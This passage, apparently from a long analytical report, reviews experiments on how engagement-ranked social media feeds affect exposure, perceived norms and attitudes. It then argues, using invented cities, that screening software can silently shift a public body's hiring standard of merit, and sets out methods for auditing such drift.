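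Users then draw conclusions from what they see. Suppose residents of the invented city write 100 posts about the screening model, and 10 of them insult the personnel department. If 6 of the first 20 posts in a resident's feed are insults, then insults make up 30% of what she reads but 10% of what people wrote. She may conclude that this is how people talk about the department now. Since people tend to treat what is common as normal, she may write more harshly herself. If her post gets many replies, the software has another example of an insult that attracts engagement. The software's predictions then influence the behaviour they predict, as with the bank whose interest rates caused defaults.

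Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Exposure is what appears on the resident's screen, her perceived norm is what she thinks other people do or approve of, and her personal attitude is what she thinks or feels herself. She might see more insults and decide that most people find them acceptable, yet still dislike them. If many residents kept quiet because they believed most people accepted insults, behaviour in the city would change even though hardly anyone's attitude had.

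### What engagement ranking shows people

The evidence is strongest for effects on what people see. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

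Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the ranked political tweets, which were angrier, 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent political ones. For politics, then, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

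A feed based on stated preferences would have its own slant. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by whether the user wanted more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Someone who read only this feed might think that her own side's insults were normal and that the other side had little to say. However, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since each user had only about twenty tweets and about half of them had already been selected for engagement.

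### Beliefs about other people

Much less research has tested whether a change in exposure changes perceived norms. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users, just after they had tweeted, how outraged they felt, and asked other users to judge this from the tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. People might therefore overestimate how angry others are even if they saw a representative sample of tweets, and a feed that favours angry tweets shows them more of the tweets they might misread. But this comparison doesn't measure how a change in ranking would affect perceived norms.

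*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large field experiment, came closer to testing that. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and another also moved down insults and moral outrage. The other three added news, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

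The researchers asked participants how an average supporter of the other party would answer questions about when violence and threatening messages are justified. Together, the five alternative feeds hardly changed this perceived norm. The estimated effect was 0.018 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.035 to 0.071. The feed that challenged stereotypes was meant to correct mistaken beliefs about other people, but its users seemed, if anything, to expect slightly more support for violence, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

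Beliefs about violence may be especially hard to change through a feed, because people also form them from news coverage of attacks and threats. Stray and colleagues didn't ask participants how acceptable they thought other people found ordinary insults, a belief closer to what engagement ranking might affect. But they did find that general trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, so at least one belief about other people changed.

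*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a more direct sign of what others think. Roughly one million Facebook users saw posts with supportive comments, opposing comments, one of each, or none. The effects varied with the political leaning of the area. Because the posts stayed the same, the design separates the influence of the comments from that of the posts. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the perceived norm, though, since a comment may persuade readers by its argument as well as by showing that somebody holds that view.

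### Rewards for outrage

There is better evidence that other people's reactions influence what users post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the rest about a less political incident, in which United Airlines had a passenger dragged off an overbooked plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish.

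When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. Brady and colleagues suggest that this small effect could add up across a network, or matter more for politicians and others with many followers. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers rewarded.

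A growing scandal could produce the same pattern without any learning, by bringing more likes one day and more outrage the next. But the result held when Brady and colleagues allowed for events on particular days. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter also found that rewards increased outrage, so the rewards probably have some effect.

Users also expressed more outrage if the people around them did, beyond what their own political views would predict. In networks where outrage was common, likes and shares made less difference to how much outrage users expressed. Brady and colleagues think people there relied more on what they saw others doing. This fits the idea that a perceived norm guides what people post, although people also choose whom to follow. Someone who has learned to write angrier tweets doesn't necessarily feel angrier or think that more anger is right.

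### Feeds that changed attitudes

Researchers have studied personal attitudes mostly through affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party. They often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feelings toward the opposing party within about a week. In the summer of 2024, they used a language model to check the feeds of 1,256 X users for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For some participants, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed, so that they saw 91% fewer than a control group. For others, it added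 such posts, so that they saw 23% more than their own control group.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party the day after the experiment, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. Anger and sadness also changed while participants scrolled, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey. They didn't test whether the change in warmth lasted.

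About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension on their experience, so people's feelings about their opponents can shift without most of them recognising that their feed has changed. The researchers made this change on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that X's own ranking causes such a shift. Hostile political posts in these feeds attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts attracted more than others. Ranking by engagement might therefore increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts. But X had already chosen all these posts for the feeds, which could hide a difference between hostile and moderate political posts in general.

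The longer experiment by Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect, a drop in affective polarization of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternative feeds. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, although this change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The effects were clearest for the feed that added news and the feed that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Support for political violence didn't change significantly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so people may not enjoy a feed more because it reduces hostility.

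Another experiment changed opinions without changing affective polarization. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 24% who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

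Switching to the ranked feed also made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. However, only a minority of participants had chosen the chronological feed, and the ranked feed may affect other people differently.

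### The 2020 election experiments

By contrast, a group of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election made large changes to feeds and found little change in attitudes. Academics ran the experiments with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), Meta could not restrict or censor the findings.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some of them. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, consistent with what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, but more political content and more untrustworthy content. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement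 about issues or political knowledge.

Other changes gave similar results. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Participants saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but they didn't become measurably less polarized. In another experiment, summarised in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, researchers removed most reshared posts for three months. People saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or on whether people saw the election as legitimate.

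The results may differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues singled out posts that were hostile to the other party, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For example, less incivility might reduce polarization while more political content increases it.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their own experiment. Among users who already had X's ranked feed, those who switched to the chronological one ended up with much the same political attitudes as those who didn't. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was gone. The 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues also turned the ranking off for people who were used to it, so its null result provides little evidence about what happened when they first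 started using a ranked feed.

### What a null result can exclude

The 2020 results are good evidence that a user's own feed does not have a large, quick effect on her political attitudes, at least if she has used the platform for some time. They are much weaker evidence about a shared norm, because the researchers changed the feeds of only a small number of users.

To make this exact, let *Y*(*d*, *s*) be the average attitude of a group of users. Here *d* is 1 if their own feeds have changed and 0 if they haven't, and *s* is the share of all users whose feeds have changed. An experiment on a few thousand people estimates roughly

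*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0).

The effect of changing the ranking for everybody is

*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0).

The second effect equals the first plus *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0), which is the effect of other people's feeds changing too. A small experiment can't measure this difference.

Suppose people rate how acceptable it is to insult a political opponent, from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. If researchers give a few users a calmer feed, those users' average falls to 39.5, a difference that a study could easily miss. If the platform gives everyone the calmer feed, insults get fewer likes, so journalists, politicians and ordinary users write fewer of them. People then see fewer insults in posts and comments, and the average falls to 34. The full effect is 6 points, twelve times what the experiment measured. The average might fall to 34.5 even among people who kept their old feed, because they would read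 many of the same writers as everyone else.

These numbers are invented, and the missing part could also be zero or in the opposite direction. For instance, writers might learn to express contempt in ways the software doesn't detect, and undo some of the improvement. Stray and colleagues expect their alternative feeds to have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, because writers would have a reason to post more constructively, but they acknowledge that their design can't estimate this.

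Munger, commenting on the 2020 experiments, points out that they could not change a platform's history or its effects on the people who produce content. If years of engagement ranking had already made public argument ruder, the treatment and control groups would both have got used to it before the study began. Even a chronological feed would contain posts by people who had learned to write for the ranking. Milli and colleagues raise the same concern about their own comparison, since the ranked feed also influences which accounts people follow. Their figures may therefore understate how much ranking has changed what people see.

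The 2020 experiments also focused on personal attitudes. Someone can feel as warm towards the other party as before and still come to believe that most people now accept insults. A null result for affective polarization doesn't rule out that change.

None of this is evidence that a shared norm has moved. Anyone who claims that Facebook made Americans less civil needs more evidence than the possibility that the experiments missed the change. A better test would change the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly read one another's posts, then compare them with communities whose feeds stayed the same. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* took a step in that direction by grouping its million users by postcode, but it assigned individuals within each group to different comments, so neighbours could see different versions of the same post.

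## Whether an unchosen change is a loss for democracy

No council or parliament decides how rude people may be on social media, so no public body loses authority when that norm shifts. A city's rule on appointments is different because elected councillors wrote it. If software changes the standard the city applies under that rule, residents may have a complaint about how the change happened, even if they have none about the result.

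### The argument

The complaint rests on four premises:

1. A public body chose a norm with some content, and not merely a word.
2. Automated decisions changed the content that the body's staff apply.
3. Nobody with authority over the norm chose the change, and the people affected could not readily see it.
4. People lose some democratic control when a norm changes in ways they cannot see, contest or reverse.

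If all four are true, people lose some democratic control when a norm changes silently. The change isn't necessarily bad overall, because people can lose control over a rule and still end up with a fairer one. The argument also doesn't cover standards that private companies may set for themselves. MultiCo could define a good trainee as it liked within the law, so the public lost no say when its HR department came to rely on match scores. Lenders are a mixed case because they have to follow a ban on discrimination that Congress wrote.

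### Whether merit had any content to lose

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) gave a well-known reason to doubt the first premise. He argued that people will never stop disagreeing about the proper use of certain words, such as "art" and "democracy", and that every side can have good arguments.

Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores and no referees. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and the champions are the team that plays the game best. Every team's supporters call their own side the champions. Speed and direction both matter, but no general principle determines how much each should count.

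A concept is open to this kind of dispute if it praises an achievement with several parts, if people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and if what counts as the achievement can change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the word must also know that others use it differently. Merit in a job seems to fit, since skill, experience and reliability all matter, employers weigh them differently, and jobs change. Gallie discussed merit only as part of social justice, which he thought had two rival readings. In one, justice means that deserving individuals get what they are due, while in the other it means that people cooperate and share what they produce, so that everyone who cooperates can have a worthwhile life.

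If merit is a concept of this kind, the city council can't have settled what merit means by writing "appointment on merit" into law. A defender of the screening model could say that it applies a different reading of merit than the officers did, and that both readings comply with the law.

Part of the answer is that a contested word still has limits. In Gallie's account, people who dispute a concept must all accept some original example that they are trying to live up to. Otherwise, they are talking about different things. For democracy, the example is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. For public appointments, it might be the replacement of patronage by open competition. A model that favoured councillors' relatives would then break the law on any reading of merit. But people who reject patronage can still disagree about career breaks.

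A better answer concerns how one reading replaces another. Gallie distinguished people who change their minds for good reasons from people who are merely won over by effective methods. A wavering supporter might switch teams after a match that shows her what fast bowling can do, and supporters of other teams can see that the match gave her a good reason, even if they don't switch. When a supplier updates a model, nobody has to argue for the new reading, and people who prefer the old one have no argument to answer. Gallie also thought that rival teams might improve each other's play, since each has to win over the others' admirers. If most employers use the same model, there are fewer rivals. Wichers makes a related point about politics in general in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, arguing that democracy was never meant to resolve people's disagreements.

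The first premise therefore needs a small correction. The council chose a range of acceptable readings of merit and left officers, appeal boards and courts to argue about which to apply. This goes beyond Gallie, who wrote about concepts, not about who has the legal authority to apply them. But the corrected premise still supports the argument, because the council never gave the supplier a say in which reading to apply.

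### Whether officials were any different

Lipsky argued that the routines of front-line officials add up to policy, which raises a problem for the second premise. Some of the welfare rulebooks he described were so long and contradictory that staff could enforce only parts of them. If the city's officers had been remaking the standard for years, the model may have changed something that the council never controlled.

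*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials used to judge for themselves whether each applicant for a student grant was gifted enough and poor enough to receive one. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

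The agency began to use computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in 1986 a new law set out the assessment in detail. Data-entry clerks replaced the officials who had made the decisions, and the computer could not take into account who had come by car. In this case, automation probably brought practice closer to what the legislature had written. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much.

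So it is fairer to compare the software with what officials would have done over the same period than with a perfect application of the law. Suppose the invented city had kept its officers, and by year 4 they were shortlisting 33% of the same applicants with career breaks. Then 7 percentage points of the fall from 40% to 24% would have happened anyway, and the other 9 would be due to the model.

A change made through software can also affect more cases than one made by an official. If one of ten officers with equal caseloads cuts her shortlisting rate for applicants with career breaks from 40% to 20%, the overall rate falls only to 38%. If a designer makes the same change in a model that reads every file, the overall rate falls to 20%. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in the Dutch agencies moved from officials to the people who turned laws into decision trees. For instance, the designers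 of the student finance system adopted an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

People could also argue with an official in person, though Lipsky noted that clients who demanded their rights risked antagonising the person whose help they needed. Until 1990, a Dutch driver caught speeding might get off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Cameras and fixed fines then replaced most of these judgments. The legislature had approved the new system, so the fixed fine wasn't a silent change. But Bovens and Zouridis call the wider transformation "insidious", because politicians approved new rules and computers without ever openly debating whether to give up individual judgment.

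A city can give its officers instructions, and councillors can question them at a meeting. Its power over a software supplier depends on the contract, and agencies that bought policy choices along with their software often couldn't explain them. Moving decisions from officers to software designers can therefore weaken democratic control, even though neither group is elected. The second premise is true only where a model has moved the standard away from what officials would have been applying by then. The democratic complaint is stronger there if the council could have corrected the officials more easily than it can correct the model.

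### Whether code is easier to check

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A person who rejects an applicant may hide the reasons or not know them. An algorithm's developers have to specify the outcome it predicts, the inputs it uses and the data it learns from. If they keep records of these choices, an investigator can examine each one.

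An investigator can also change one fact in an application and run it through the model again. In the invented city, she could take 500 applications with career breaks, fill the gaps with ordinary employment, and count how many more the model would shortlist. She couldn't do this reliably with the officers, who might remember the files or guess what she was looking for.

This seriously challenges the third premise, because it means automation could make a change in the standard easier to see. Kleinberg and his co-authors add that writing an algorithm forces people to be specific about trade-offs between values. A council that had to approve the target variable would need to discuss whether supervisors' ratings measure merit.

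However, they say these benefits won't arise without suitable legal requirements. A rejected applicant in the city has only her own application and one letter. She can't run the model again, and she wouldn't know to ask about career breaks unless she had met other people with the same experience. The third premise can therefore be true in one city and false in another that uses the same model. If a city tested every update beforehand and published the results in a form residents could understand, both the premise and the argument would fail there.

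Recent writers disagree about how much to expect from such checks. In the March 2026 working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn of "unauditable authority", where systems are so opaque, make so many decisions and are so hard for outsiders to access that existing oversight can't keep up. They also describe "normative centralization", where a government that buys an advanced AI system also gets the values its developer built in, so some of the power to set norms passes from elected officials to the developer.

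Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how overworked officials gradually adopt an algorithm's recommendation as the default and then as the rule. The officials who are supposed to check it seldom overrule it, partly because their institution discourages this and partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota's example is the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The case shows how much harm a system can do before anyone corrects it. But the scandal also contributed to the government's resignation in 2021, so the public did find out and respond, though too late for many of the families.

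Giovanola (2026) argues in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that democratic erosion can look like convenience and efficiency, but that AI could also make institutions more responsive and help civil society hold them to account. The outcome depends on how people design, deploy and govern the technology. Kleinberg and his co-authors also argue that the gains depend on safeguards. None of these works measures how often public bodies have such safeguards, so they can't show which outcome is more common.

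Sorota accepts that AI can make some decisions less biased, but doesn't think transparency would be enough, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". If an auditor told the rejected applicant how many points she had lost for her career break, she would understand the decision but might have no way to change it.

### What democratic control requires

The fourth premise depends on what it means for people to control a norm. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "will-based" approach to political legitimacy over approaches based on benefits or merit. Roughly, legitimacy depends on whether the people control the government that imposes laws on them, and good results can't replace that control. In Pettit's account of popular control, citizens share equally in influencing the government and in setting the direction of that influence,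 and each of them must be ready to accept that direction.

Elections alone give people little control over something as specific as the treatment of career breaks, so people also need ways to contest particular decisions, such as appeals, courts or public protest. But residents can't challenge a change they don't know about, and a successful challenge achieves little if the city no longer has staff who can assess applications without the model.

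Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call a similar idea "collective self-determination", a society's ability to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. People tell institutions what they want, institutions make decisions, and people use what they learn about those decisions to decide what to ask for next. A silent norm change interrupts the last step, because residents who believe that merit still means what it meant in year 1 have no reason to ask the council for anything different.

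### Two cities with the same standard

Easton and Weston are invented cities with the same law on merit and the same kinds of applicants. At first, both shortlist 40% of applicants with career breaks.

In Easton, a councillor proposes deducting points for long gaps in employment. Personnel officers tell a public meeting that knowledge of building regulations goes out of date. A woman brought by a carers' group argues that she learned a lot from managing her father's care and finances for four years. The council votes 8 to 5 for the deduction and promises to review it after three years.

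In Weston, nobody proposes a change. The supplier of the screening model sends six updates over three years, and each one gives slightly more weight to recent employment because this helps the model predict supervisors' ratings. After the sixth update, Weston's model gives the same result on every application as Easton's new rule. Both cities now shortlist 24% of applicants with career breaks.

Even someone who values democracy purely for its results has a reason to prefer Easton's position, unless they care only about how the cities treat applicants now. Easton's councillors have to vote again to change their rule, whereas Weston's next update could cut the rate to 10% without anyone in the city intending it. People often defend elections on the grounds that they make it harder for a small group to take over the powers of government, and Weston has unintentionally given a supplier some of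 those powers.

A rejected applicant also has different options in each city. In Easton she can read the rule, find out which eight councillors voted for it, support the carers' group at the review, or ask a court whether the deduction is compatible with merit. In Weston she would first have to discover that there is anything to oppose. Sorota, drawing on an argument from Hegel that Francis Fukuyama revived, thinks that people want their society to recognise them as free and equal, and that software can't give them this recognition. The woman who spoke in Easton lost the vote, but the councillors had to listen to her before they decided.

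The difference would remain even if Weston's supplier had surveyed residents, found that most favoured a deduction for career breaks, and adjusted the model to match. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* points out that even if an AI system could identify people's judgments, nothing would ensure that they had formed those judgments through informed debate. Democracy also requires people to make a decision together and be accountable for it, whereas Weston's residents would only have supplied data for the supplier's decision.

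Easton's vote could have been much worse. If the councillors hadn't read the proposal and nobody had come to the meeting, residents would have had little influence over the decision, and the two cities would differ less. But Easton would still have a public record of the change, which its residents could use at the next election.

### If the new standard is better

Now suppose the change went the other way. Officers in both cities used to shortlist only 24% of applicants with career breaks because they were prejudiced against gaps, and both cities now shortlist 40%. In Weston, the supplier's updates caused the increase. A tool can improve on human judgment, as the AI in Avery and colleagues' hiring experiment seems to have done. A Weston woman who gets an interview after years of caring for her father has gained something important. Few people would want the city to keep rejecting applicants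 like her until the council voted.

If legitimacy depended only on benefits, this would answer the complaint. Pettit cites the legal scholar Martin Krygier's observation that people call a law "arbitrary" either because someone imposed it wilfully or because its content is unjustified. Weston's new standard is well justified, so only the first kind of complaint could apply.

The change can be called wilful even though the supplier was only trying to predict ratings, because the supplier could have moved the standard in the opposite direction and residents would have been no better able to stop it. In the republican tradition to which Pettit belongs, people who depend on someone else's goodwill lack freedom even while that person treats them well.

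The loss does seem small in this version, because the officers' prejudice had no public backing either. The updates replaced one unapproved standard with another that was closer to the law's aim, and that improvement probably outweighs whatever control residents lost. But Weston could have had both the better standard and public control, because the council could have kept the updates and then debated them. The chance that a new standard is better is therefore a good reason not to reverse every silent change, but a weak reason to keep the public from debating such changes.

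### If residents come to approve

Suppose again that Weston's rate fell to 24%. In year 6, 70% of residents surveyed say the city's hiring is fair. One might conclude that they have consented to the new standard.

But people tend to treat what is common as normal, so the change itself may have led residents to approve of it. If the updates had instead raised the rate to 60% and 70% of residents would have approved of that too, their approval is no evidence that they favour the standard they have. If most of them would have objected, their approval is stronger evidence.

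People can approve of a change after considering it and still have no control over it, just as a farmer may be pleased with the weather without influencing it. On Pettit's account, control requires both influence and a direction that people are ready to accept, and Weston's residents have only the second. A lack of protest is even weaker evidence, since people may not have noticed the change. For example, state policymakers fought the use of credit scores in car insurance once they became aware of it.

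Ratification is a better form of approval. Weston's council could publish the old and new rates, explain what the model does with career breaks, make sure the city could return to the earlier standard, and then vote. If it kept the new standard, Weston would from then on be in much the same position as Easton. But the vote couldn't give a say to the people the city had already rejected. Similarly, Australia's Parliament could decide many years later to validate the practice of spreading benefit recipients' earnings across fortnights, but it couldn't give those recipients a chance to contest the practice when it first affected them.

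A council can't debate every software update, any more than it could debate every habit of its officers. Bovens and Zouridis proposed several other ways to keep automated administration under public control. Parliament would review the choices made in automating a law before the system was used, and agencies would publish their decision trees online for citizens and interest groups to check. Client panels would report unjust results, and hardship clauses would let people raise circumstances that the program leaves out.

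These proposals date from 2002 and were mainly for systems that follow written rules. A student can trace her grant through a decision tree, but a job applicant would learn almost nothing from the millions of numbers inside a large model. A hardship clause would work with either kind of system. Under such a clause, the woman who had cared for her father could ask an officer to read her covering letter. If officers granted many requests like hers, the council would learn that it needed to decide how to treat career breaks.

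## How to detect that a norm has moved

Before a council can vote on an unnoticed change in its hiring standard, someone has to find the change. That means comparing the standard at two dates, and organisations often have good records only for the later date.

### The missing baseline

Suppose an auditor visits the invented city in year 4 and asks for its shortlisting rates. The department exports them from the screening software, whose data starts in year 2, when the city began using the model. The department shortlisted 24% of applicants with career breaks in each of the three years, so the auditor reports a stable standard. The rate was 40% in year 1, but that figure was in the officers' old spreadsheets, which the department deleted when it changed systems. Anyone who looks at the remaining records will take 24% for the normal rate.

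To avoid this, the city has to save a sample of the files themselves, with the officers' decisions and reasons. If it kept only the 40% figure, a later auditor couldn't tell whether the standard had changed or weaker candidates had applied. The city should also have pairs of officers decide some of the same files separately. If two officers disagree on 15% of files, a model that disagrees with them as often may still be applying the same standard, unless its disagreements mostly go against one kind of applicant.

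The record should cover more than one year, since a single year may be unusual, and the city has to collect it before the switch. MultiCo could not make a before-and-after comparison because its recruiters adopted the algorithm unevenly.

A baseline shows how far a standard has moved and in which direction, but not whether the move was an improvement, so the baseline itself doesn't have to be a good standard. For example, someone who measured from Australia's restrictive public service law of 1922 would record decades of change, much of it for the better.

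### Splitting the city's figures

If the city kept its year-1 figures, it can work out how much of the change in its overall rate came from a different mix of applicants.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants without a career break | 60% | 75% |
| Share of applicants with a career break | 40% | 25% |
| Shortlisting rate without a career break | 50% | 54% |
| Shortlisting rate with a career break | 40% | 24% |

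The overall rate in year 1 was 0.60 × 50 + 0.40 × 40 = 46%. In year 4 it was 0.75 × 54 + 0.25 × 24 = 46.5%.

To find the effect of the changed mix, multiply the change in each group's share by the group's average rate over the two years:

- Without a career break: +0.15 × 52 = +7.8 points
- With a career break: −0.15 × 32 = −4.8 points
- Total: +3.0 points

To find the effect of the changed standard, multiply the change in each group's rate by the group's average share:

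- Without a career break: +4 × 0.675 = +2.7 points
- With a career break: −16 × 0.325 = −5.2 points
- Total: −2.5 points

Together, these effects add up to the 0.5-point rise. People with career breaks had the lower rate in both years, so the overall rate rose as their share of the pool shrank. The changed standard lowered the overall rate by nearly as much.

The split depends on which shares the analyst uses to weight the changes in the groups' rates. With the year-1 shares instead of the average, the effect of the standard is −4.0 points, and with the year-4 shares it is −1.0. Changes in the two groups can also cancel out in the total. If the rate for people without career breaks had risen by 7.7 points instead of 4, the effect of the standard would have been about zero, even though the other group's rate had still fallen by 16. The city should therefore publish each group's figure as well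 as the sum.

Calling the −2.5 points "the changed standard" also assumes that the applicants in each group were as well qualified in year 4 as in year 1, and they may not have been. People with career breaks may have heard that the city seldom shortlisted them, and those with the best prospects elsewhere may have stopped applying. Then part of the fall from 40% to 24% would come from weaker applicants, and the model would have caused part of the change in the mix.

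### Deciding the same files again

A fixed set of files removes this uncertainty. Before the model goes into use, the department sets aside, say, 400 past applications, 200 of them with career breaks, along with the officers' decisions. It runs the same files through the current model every year and after every update. The applicants haven't changed, so any difference in the results must come from how the city decides.

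Suppose the officers shortlisted 80 of the 200 people with career breaks and the model shortlists 48, with 40 people losing their place and 8 others gaining one. If these 48 differences were like ordinary disagreements between two officers, about half should go each way. A split as uneven as 40 to 8 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

This is the best way to check an update because the department can do it before the update affects anyone. But it can't detect a frozen standard. A model that nobody retrains gives the same answers every year, so it would keep passing the test even after employers elsewhere had stopped caring about career breaks.

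The files also become outdated. An application from year 1 may list software that nobody uses by year 8, and a newer model may reasonably mark it down. Old files also contain no covering letters written by chatbots. The department can replace a fifth of the set each year, so that consecutive years still share most of their files. Someone other than the supplier should keep the set, because the supplier could otherwise adjust the model to do well on those files.

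### People who decide without the model

To detect a frozen standard, the city needs to know what people would decide today. Each year it can pick some applications at random, have officers decide them without seeing the model's score, and run the model on them only for comparison.

Suppose that in year 4 the officers shortlist 33% of the sampled applicants with career breaks, and the model would shortlist 24%. The model then accounts for 9 points of the 16-point fall in the rate since year 1.

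The sample has to be fairly large. If 10,000 people apply and 2,500 of them have career breaks, a 5% sample contains about 125 people with career breaks, and the officers' 33% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. With 500 such people in the sample, the margin is about 4 points.

A bigger weakness is that the officers may have absorbed the model's standard, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. If they see scores on all the other days of the week, their blind decisions may drift towards the model's and close the gap. The department might then report that the model matches human judgment. A few officers who never use the model would give a better comparison, and several cities could share the cost of employing them.

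Some applicants will also object that a lottery decided whether a person or a program assessed them. The city could reduce the harm by interviewing anyone in the sample whom either the officers or the model would have picked.

### Asking the public

None of this shows whether residents' idea of fairness has changed, so the city can also ask a random sample of residents about the same short cases every year, in the same words. For example, it might ask whether a shortlist would be fair if it left out a woman with good references who spent four years caring for her father. It should also ask respondents what they think most other residents would say.

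The second question can reveal a change that the first would miss. Suppose 30% of residents call the rejection fair in year 1 and year 6, but their average guess at how many others would rises from 35% to 55%. Residents' own views haven't changed, but the perceived norm has moved, and people who still object may be keeping quiet. With 1,000 respondents a year, the share who call the rejection fair would have to change by more than about 4 points to stand out from chance.

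A survey can't identify the cause, since a recession or a newspaper campaign could also change the answers. Even if the wording stays the same, by year 10 people may imagine something different when they read about a gap in employment. And a city that surveys a new sample each year can't tell whether individuals changed their minds or younger residents replaced older ones, unless it also follows some of the same people over time.

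### Reading the reasons

Most offices keep a record of their reasons for rejecting people. An analyst can sample these reasons from each year and count, for example, how many mention a career break, or how many are specific enough for the applicant to dispute. If the records begin before the software was introduced, this is one of the few methods that can establish the earlier norm after the fact.

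Written reasons may not be the real ones. An officer might dislike a gap in an applicant's work history but write "insufficient experience". Once a language model drafts the rejection letters, a new template could change all of them at once without affecting who gets shortlisted. The shortlist could also change without any change in the letters. An analyst who read only the software-generated explanations in American disability claims might learn more about the software's menus than about the examiners' thinking.

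The analysts' standard may also shift as they read, as the students' did in Levari and colleagues' study. Analysts should read letters from all years in random order, with the dates hidden. If they use a language model to do the counting, they should use the same version for every year.

### Early and late adopters

A neighbouring city that hasn't bought the model can provide another comparison. Suppose both cities shortlisted 40% of applicants with career breaks in year 1. By year 4 the invented city shortlists 24% and its neighbour, which still relies on officers, shortlists 33%. The estimated effect of the model is

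(24 − 40) − (33 − 40) = −9 points.

This agrees with the result from the blind sample but doesn't require the city to set up its own control group. Unlike a comparison between model versions, it can detect a change that happened on the model's first day.

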